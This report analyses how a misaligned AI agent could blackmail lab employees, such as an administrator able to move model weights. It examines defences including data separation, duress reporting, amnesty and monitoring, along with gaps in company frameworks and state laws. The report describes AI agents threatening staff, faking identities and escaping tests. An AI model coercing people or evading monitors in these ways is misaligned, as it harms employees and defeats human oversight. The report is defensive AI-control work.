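Data separation means keeping such records in systems that the agent can't reach. Suppose one mailbox in 500 contains a secret serious enough for blackmail. An agent that can read 2,000 mailboxes has about a 98% chance of having access to at least one such secret. Limiting the agent to the 50 mailboxes it needs for its work would reduce the chance to about 10%. The one-in-500 figure is invented, but for any rare secret, an agent with access to fewer mailboxes is less likely to find one.

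Many agents don't need mailboxes. The hypothetical agent's job was to sort support requests, so the lab could have sent it only those requests. Agents with different jobs shouldn't share a memory. An agent's working files may still contain private facts after it has lost access to the original records, so the lab should delete them when a task ends.

Access tends to accumulate unless someone revokes it. Martin and Mercer point out that employees often keep old permissions when they change roles, and that an AI agent could gain access by telling a systems manager that it needs the access to do its work. The manager should therefore check that claim with the people who use the agent's work. Permissions that expire automatically would help with both agents and staff.

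Separation makes agents less useful and leaves some leverage in place. An assistant that manages one executive's mail still has access to that executive's secrets. Employees also confide in chatbots and discuss personnel matters in ordinary email instead of the protected system. Language models can also identify the owners of many anonymous accounts from public posts, as Lermen and colleagues showed.

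### When the vetting file leaks

Governments ask clearance applicants about their secrets partly to find out who could be blackmailed, but the answers can themselves become leverage. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, of whom 19.7 million were applicants and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. The records included applicants' answers to questions about their debts, drug use, psychological treatment, relatives and foreign contacts, and some also included findings from investigators' interviews. US officials suspected Chinese hackers.

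*The Origins of SEAD 4*, an article by the law firm Tully Legal, describes an earlier step toward this kind of risk. In 1972 the Defense Department combined the background investigations of the Army, Navy and Air Force, which also put the records in one database that hackers could later target.

There is no public evidence that anyone has used the stolen files to blackmail an employee. Honest applicants had some protection, since nobody could threaten to tell the government what it already knew. But a husband or neighbor might not know, and the files also held information about relatives who had never applied. Telling an employer a secret removes only the threat of telling the employer, and it can create new leverage if the employer lets the file leak.

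AI-run monitoring could create the same problem inside a lab. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, suggests that AI could strengthen the screening of job applicants by analyzing large amounts of public data, and could help find signs of human and AI insiders. This might well catch some dishonest people. But a system that looks for debt, distress and grievances collects much of what a blackmailer would want, and a misaligned model running it would already have that information.

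A lab can reduce this danger by collecting less vetting information, deleting records once it no longer needs them, and barring every general-purpose agent from those that remain. If it uses a model to analyze the records, that model shouldn't be able to message staff or pass its findings to other agents.

### How a duress scheme would work

Duress reporting is a protected way for employees to say that someone is threatening them. Suppose the administrator receives the agent's message at 8 p.m., while the transfer is waiting for her approval.

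An employee threatened by the agent needs a way to report it that the agent can't read. The agent has access to staff mail, so an email to security could warn it before anyone acts. A phone number printed on her badge would be better, if a person answers it at any hour. The lab also has to keep the follow-up hidden from the agent, which could learn just as much from an automatic meeting transcript or a case note stored where it can read it.

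Before a blackmailed insider explains the threat, she will want to know what will happen to her secret. The lab needs a written promise, made before any crisis, that says who will learn the secret, that they will use it only to deal with the threat, and that it won't be grounds for discipline. The promise also needs to state its exceptions, such as conduct that puts other people in danger, and to make clear that the lab can't bind prosecutors.

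The promise is harder to write for someone who has already complied. Employees would have less reason to refuse a threat if the lab forgave everything, but those who gave in would be encouraged to stay silent if it forgave nothing. A reasonable compromise is to protect the job of anyone who reports their first act of compliance within a day, while the lab may still be able to undo the damage. People might invent threats to escape punishment for their own misconduct, but when they accuse the lab's own agent, the lab can usually check the story against the agent's logs.

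Security should first stop the agent and any messages it has queued, then suspend the administrator's right to transfer weights. If she lost access while the agent was still running, it might infer that she had reported it and send the old messages. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that the US government adopt protocols for promptly containing a model, revoking its permissions and formally reviewing it when monitoring shows warning signs. An employee's report should be enough to start the same process.

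Suspending an insider's access after she reports a threat protects her, because she can no longer deliver what any copy of the agent demands. But suspension will feel like an accusation unless it happens to everyone who reports. Directive 4 leaves suspension to officials' judgment, so a person who loses access may wonder what the officials think of her. An automatic suspension, on full pay and with a fixed review date, would not indicate whether the lab trusts her.

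Families may need help as well. When a threat mentions relatives, the lab should be able to contact the police, check that the relatives are safe and pay for them to stay somewhere else. If the administrator mainly fears that her husband will find out, a counselor could help her tell him herself.

An employee who reports a threat and the person who takes the report each need to verify the other's identity. Claude Mythos 5 created false identities during the British government's test in July 2026, and an agent could do the same inside a company. It might pose as a threatened employee to get an honest supervisor's access suspended, or pose as security staff and tell a real victim that the problem is over. The person taking the report should therefore call the employee back on a number already on file or meet them face to face, and employees should check messages from security the same way.

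Finally, the lab has to rehearse its response. ODNI's Directive 3 requires agencies to remind staff of their reporting duties every year, but a reminder doesn't show whether anyone can stop an AI agent after hours. A drill can measure the time from the first call to the shutdown, and can include a scenario in which the head of security is the person under threat. It should use volunteers who know it's a drill, because sending fake blackmail to unsuspecting employees would be cruel and might teach them to dismiss a real threat as a test.

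Most employees in MITRE's study didn't report the simulated recruitment messages, and some people will stay silent however good the reporting scheme is. A lab should therefore also scan its agents' outgoing messages for threats and hold suspicious ones for a person to read. This could catch a threat before the target sees it, though a veiled one might get through.

### Does amnesty bring people forward?

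No study seems to have directly tested whether amnesty makes blackmailed employees more likely to report. Sarbin recounts one case in which a woman came forward without any such promise. Foreign agents threatened to reveal that she was a lesbian unless she spied for them. She refused and reported them, which meant revealing her secret to the authorities. The anecdote came from the head of the Defense Investigative Service, and it can't show how many others kept quiet.

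Aviation has better data on a less frightening kind of confession. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made air traffic controllers' reports of their own mistakes confidential and protected the controllers from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The same law made reporting compulsory, so protection from punishment can't explain the whole increase, and most of the mistakes would have been less shameful than the secrets a blackmailer uses.

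Who receives the report also seems to matter. When the US aviation regulator launched a similar program in 1975, it worried that pilots wouldn't trust an agency that could punish them. NASA, which couldn't punish them, took over the reports in 1976 and removes the names from them. A lab could likewise let an outside organization receive the first report, as long as that organization could get the agent stopped immediately.

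Price-fixing cases offer evidence on whether amnesty gets people who have already done wrong to confess. In 1993 the US Justice Department made leniency automatic for the first company to confess to a cartel before an investigation began. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month, partly because cartel members race to confess first. An insider who has given in to an AI usually has no such rival, so an amnesty might have a smaller effect. But the increase suggests that a definite promise of leniency works better than the possibility of it, which is most of what the US clearance rules offer.

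### The cost of watching employees

Closer monitoring of staff, which many security specialists would add to these measures, faces an old legal objection. In 1969 a federal appeals court ruled for Clifford Norton, whom NASA had fired for homosexual conduct. Judge David Bazelon wrote that enforcing conventional morality in employees' private lives was "at war with elementary concepts of liberty, privacy, and diversity." A lab that monitored its staff for anything a blackmailer might use would have to look into the same parts of their lives, even if it intended to protect them.

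Sarbin worried about how officials interpret the findings of such inquiries. The clearance rules of his time told them to use common sense, which he warned "could be interpreted as common prejudice." An AI trained on their past decisions could learn the same prejudice and apply it to thousands of people at once.

Monitoring can also damage the sense of responsibility that security depends on. In an experiment that Chase Thiel and colleagues published in 2022, American workers who had been told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more than those who hadn't. The researchers explained that people who feel watched feel less responsible for their own conduct. The task was minor, so the result may not carry over to staff who guard model weights, but it is evidence against assuming that more surveillance always makes people behave better.

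Even an accurate system for detecting coercion would mostly flag people who aren't being coerced. Suppose a lab checks 3,000 employees every month, and the system wrongly flags 1% of them each time. That makes about 360 false alarms a year. If an AI coerces one employee that year and the system has an 80% chance of detecting it, investigators would find an average of 0.8 real cases alongside those false alarms. Each false alarm would also lead to an inquiry that adds private facts to an employee's file.

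The same error rate would matter far less if the lab monitored sensitive actions instead of people. At ten weight transfers a month, it would produce about one false alarm a year. Staff would probably also accept this monitoring more readily, since it would cover their use of the lab's most dangerous files and not their marriages or bank accounts. It wouldn't catch a manager who softened a report under threat, so the lab would still depend heavily on people coming forward in such cases.

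Under ODNI's Directive 3, US clearance holders must also report colleagues' drinking, heavy debts and apparent mental health problems if these might affect security. This may bring some cases to light early, but it also gives people a reason to hide their troubles from the colleagues who could help them. Martin and Mercer, who support monitoring, admit that specialists still struggle to find reliable signs that someone is becoming an insider risk. Because these signs are so unreliable, offering confidential help with debts, addiction or a failing marriage is probably a better use of resources than searching for people who have these problems. Such help can remove leverage before anyone uses it, and an employee who has already received help is more likely to report a threat.

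## What do AI companies and governments now require?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say a second person must approve access to their model weights, so a coerced administrator at either company shouldn't be able to release the weights alone. But their main security documents don't describe a way for a threatened employee to report coercion. US state laws let developers decide most of what goes into their safety plans.

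### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the precautions the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Half of it concerns protecting model weights from theft. Anthropic lists "coercing employees to assist in attacks" as one way to steal them, alongside breaking into offices and planting surveillance devices.

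But the standard covers only some of the employees whom an attacker might coerce. It covers what Anthropic calls "basic" insiders, who have no access, permanent or temporary, to the systems that process model weights. It excludes anyone working for a foreign state and "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access.

The administrator in the invented case has no special skill and no plan to steal anything, but she would count as sophisticated because her job lets her move the weights. The standard therefore leaves out the people an AI would have most reason to threaten if it wanted to steal weights.

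That exclusion was new. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. Before May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its public history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude the wider group, and activated ASL-3 later the same month. It called the revision minor, but the change matters quite a lot for coercion by an AI, because a model could threaten an employee who has no connection to a state.

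These insiders are out of scope, but Anthropic still restricts their access to the weights. It says that anyone who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization, and that the permission then expires. It had also started to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called these limits preliminary. Both controls would apply to the administrator, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its defenses as a whole would hold against someone in her position, and it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to those defenses. In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the announcement that accompanied the fuller document, Anthropic promised to keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders.

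The attackers Anthropic names in the standard are all human, such as criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies. Anthropic covers misaligned models in separate documents. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Later that month, version 3.0 of the policy added Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models Anthropic has deployed.

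When the work is divided this way, neither team may feel responsible for a coerced insider, because she falls under both subjects. The division is still reasonable, since thieves and misaligned models call for different experts. Outside researchers divide the work too. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) maps how a misaligned system that does a lab's research could escape human control. It includes only routes on which the AI carries out every step without human involvement, so a lab that used it as a checklist would miss the coerced administrator.

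Anthropic protects employees who report that the company has broken its own policy. In March 2026 it published an updated version of these rules, with more reporting channels and a way to ask informal questions. But an employee who is being blackmailed may have no violation to report. Anthropic came closer to a system for reporting coercion in October 2024, when it described plans, which it called non-binding, for an insider threat program that would encourage staff to report risks.

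### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous ability. For High models, OpenAI requires least-privilege access and regular outside audits, and says that several people should approve changes to critical infrastructure. For Critical models, the safeguards must also withstand malicious insiders and misaligned models during development.

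OpenAI lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model. One suggestion for the misaligned model is a system that enforces human approval of the agent's actions. This assumes the approver is free to say no. If the agent can threaten her, the safeguard depends on her willingness to refuse despite the threat.

The same version made safety drills a lower priority because OpenAI preferred to test its safeguards by attacking them continuously. That is probably a better way to find technical flaws, but unlike a drill, it won't show whether anyone answers the phone when a frightened employee calls after hours.

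Decisions about deployment also depend heavily on one person. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but can't block a launch. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. A threat against that person could therefore succeed without a second approval, at least until the board stepped in.

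OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists multi-party approval among the controls that protect unreleased model weights. In the entry on insider threats, OpenAI says it screens and trains employees and contractors and watches for unusual activity. It also says there that it runs models in sandboxes and restricts the data they can send out, so it apparently counts its models among the possible insiders.

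OpenAI comes closest to naming coercion by an AI in this framework's definition of losing control of a model, which includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. But the framework is about severe harm, such as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The theft of a leading model's weights might do that much damage, but postponing one safety test under threat would not, at least directly. The small favors that are easiest to extract would therefore probably fall below the threshold.

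### What changed after July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to strengthen its controls on models much more visibly than its support for staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, described stronger isolation for risky work, fewer permanent access rights and a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

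OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system picks up something concerning. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. That is far quicker than the three days AISI took in July, but it could still be too slow to stop model weights being copied out over a fast connection. At 1 gigabit a second, an hour is enough to send nearly half of a one-terabyte file, or all of a version a tenth of the size.

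The investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's list doesn't mention threats against employees. A threat made to get model weights could well count as an attempt to defeat safeguards, but a monitor is more likely to detect one if its instructions mention threats.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) extends monitoring to every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. OpenAI also says it believes the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. It relies most on sandboxes during research, when it is least sure that a model is aligned. Once employees use the model for practical work, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and other controls, because the model has broader access. An agent that sorts support requests and reads staff mail would be at this later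 stage, where a sandbox protects staff less.

These changes came before OpenAI had finished rewriting the rules behind them. In 2025 it said that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could no longer rule out that level for a model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported eleven days later that OpenAI was still rewriting the rules. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that by November 5 the company had released a model with a Critical rating to a small group of vetted customers.

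### How the company documents compare

| Document | Covers human insiders | Covers an AI acting through insiders | Requires dual authorization | Provides duress reporting | Outsiders check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | Yes, but not those who can get access to systems that process weights | Not stated; it lists coercion of employees as a method of attack | Yes, for access to weights | Not stated | Yes, through audits, certifications and simulated attacks |
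| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Yes | Not stated; it treats malicious people and misaligned models separately | For changes to critical infrastructure; access to models "may require" extra approval | Not stated; staff can report violations of the framework | Yes, through regular security audits |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Yes, employees and contractors | Partly; it counts extortion by a model as loss of control | Yes, as one of the controls on unreleased weights | Not stated; staff can report safety incidents | Yes, through audits, certifications and simulated attacks |

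Outside auditors check both companies' security, but these checks are limited. Both companies hold a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and both undergo SOC 2 audits, in which an accountant examines whether a company's controls work as described. An auditor could confirm that weight transfers need two approvals without asking what happens when an AI threatens one of the approvers. Anthropic says that outside auditors suggested important improvements to its early ASL-3 design, but it doesn't say what they were.

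The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security recommendations on RAND's security levels. For some dangerous abilities, it recommends at least level 2, which RAND didn't design to stop insiders. This version also added harmful manipulation as a risk, mainly the risk that people might misuse a model to change others' beliefs and behavior on a large scale. That is closer to persuasion than to threatening one employee.

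### Which duties are binding

| Rule | Legal force | Key date | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Published July 2025 | Security measures that cover insiders and models |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | In effect since January 2026 | A published safety framework and regular reports on risks from internal use |
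| New York's RAISE Act | Binding once in effect | January 1, 2027 | Nearly the same duties on internal use as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding | Audits from January 2028 | Outside audits of whether a company follows its own plan |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signed September 29, 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |

The EU Code goes furthest on insiders. Its safety and security chapter asks companies to guard against insider threats, including models that copy their own weights or sabotage work. It also asks for background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code, while xAI signed only that chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but can show this another way.

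The American state laws mostly require companies to follow their own written policies. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The state can penalize a developer for breaking its framework, which makes OpenAI's statement about multi-party approval enforceable. But OpenAI can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes and explains any important change within 30 days.

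The California and New York laws require a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally but, as Transformer points out, don't specify what that description has to contain. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told the magazine that nothing requires the safety practices to meet a minimum standard. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its plan, not whether the plan is adequate, so a company whose plan never mentions coerced employees could pass every year.

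The largest developers report to California on internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but companies opposed this requirement and legislators dropped it. One adviser in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports and can write to the attorney general if one is alarming. According to Transformer, even the governor can't legally force a developer to do anything about an alarming report. New York may end up stricter, since its Department of Financial Services will have the power to issue regulations.

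A failed attempt at blackmail might never be reported to a regulator. The legal researcher Mackenzie Arnold thought that even the Hugging Face attack didn't seem to qualify as a reportable incident under any of the three state laws. In California, the theft of model weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. Developers there must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. An agent that secretly threatened an administrator might meet that test, but a lab that shut it down within the hour could argue that the risk hadn't increased.

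The White House accord, which President Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, adds no enforceable duty. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Its external auditors could be useful if they ask about threats to staff, but a company could legally ignore them.

### Security practice inside OpenAI

A company's written framework is weaker evidence of its practices than what its employees see. On September 29, 2026, *The New York Times* published an investigation of security at OpenAI, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. It reported that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible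 to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

This matters for coercion because a duress scheme depends on people expecting reports to lead to action. An employee who has seen colleagues raise a technical problem without result has less reason to trust the company with a secret about her own life.

The investigation also describes a possible source of leverage. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron used one of Anthropic's models to find a way into OpenAI's systems. One of them said the flaw could have given him full access to Slack, the messaging service that OpenAI's staff use. An outsider's AI, as well as an agent the company had given access, could therefore have read their private messages. OpenAI's security chief first called the researchers' efforts "pretty sad" but later apologized, and the company paid them $6,500.

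OpenAI told the *Times* that it took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and had acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers found. It also acknowledged "a need to move faster". The employees spoke anonymously, and the *Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the newspaper's reporters saw the messages, and some of the outside researchers gave their names.

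A later Reuters investigation found similar complaints. AsiaOne's November 4 reprint, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), cites five people who said staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Contrary to the principle of least privilege, anyone who could open the company's main code repository could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. This seems to conflict with TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*, which a year earlier described fingerprint scans at the offices and new limits on who could see sensitive projects. Both accounts could be true if the limits applied only to certain projects. OpenAI says its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main one doesn't contain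 model weights.

According to the same article, the Justice Department announced on October 13 that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company, and he had used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. These are allegations, and they describe recruitment, not blackmail. If the filing is right, though, a workplace AI tool made it easy to gather information about particular colleagues, and an AI agent acting for its own ends could run the same searches.

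OpenAI has since put more people and money into security. A source told Reuters that the company reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* quotes a November 3 company post announcing an exercise in which outside researchers will try to find weaknesses in its defenses. The company also raised its top reward for reporting a flaw to $172,000, more than 26 times what Hacktron received. These steps should help against hacking and so make it harder to steal employees' messages, but they don't give a threatened employee anyone to call.

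Most of this reporting concerns one company, which doesn't mean the others are safer. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked other computer systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told the *Times* that OpenAI's security seemed very bad but that its rivals were not much better.

### Cloud staff and officials

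A lab can discipline or protect its own employees, but it can set rules for a cloud company's technicians only through a contract with that company. Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have equivalent security, including protection against insiders and a requirement that access be approved. OpenAI vets and monitors its suppliers, and says that access controls and inspections protect the buildings that host its weights. Outsiders can't easily tell how well a cloud company follows such terms.

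It isn't clear which promises apply to these technicians. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on LessWrong, notes that Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams and argues that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run its models. Readers disagreed about whether employees of those companies count as "insiders" in Anthropic's policy. If they do, the policy excludes anyone with access to the machines that process the weights. Otherwise, the promise about corporate espionage still doesn't cover a technician whom an AI has threatened, since she isn't spying for her employer.

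Reporting is also harder across two companies. A cloud technician threatened by an AI agent would naturally tell her own security department, but only the lab may be able to stop the agent, and the lab can't suspend her access to the building. A contract could require each company to keep someone on duty at all hours who can act on the other's report, and could extend the promise of confidentiality to both companies. The lists of partner duties in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard include audit logs and penetration tests but no such arrangement.

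The labs' policies don't cover government officials. Federal clearance directives require many officials who handle classified information to report blackmail, but they place no such duty on a state employee without a clearance. Members of Congress don't go through the background investigations that their staff need for a clearance. The state AI laws regulate developers, so they don't set rules for how an agency protects its own reviewers.

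Under California's arrangement, if one adviser reads every confidential report, a threat to that person could stop an alarming report from going any further, and the public wouldn't know it existed. The adviser has little formal power, so a misaligned AI would gain only silence or delay. If a second official also read each report independently, most of that gain would disappear, at far less cost than isolating a data center.
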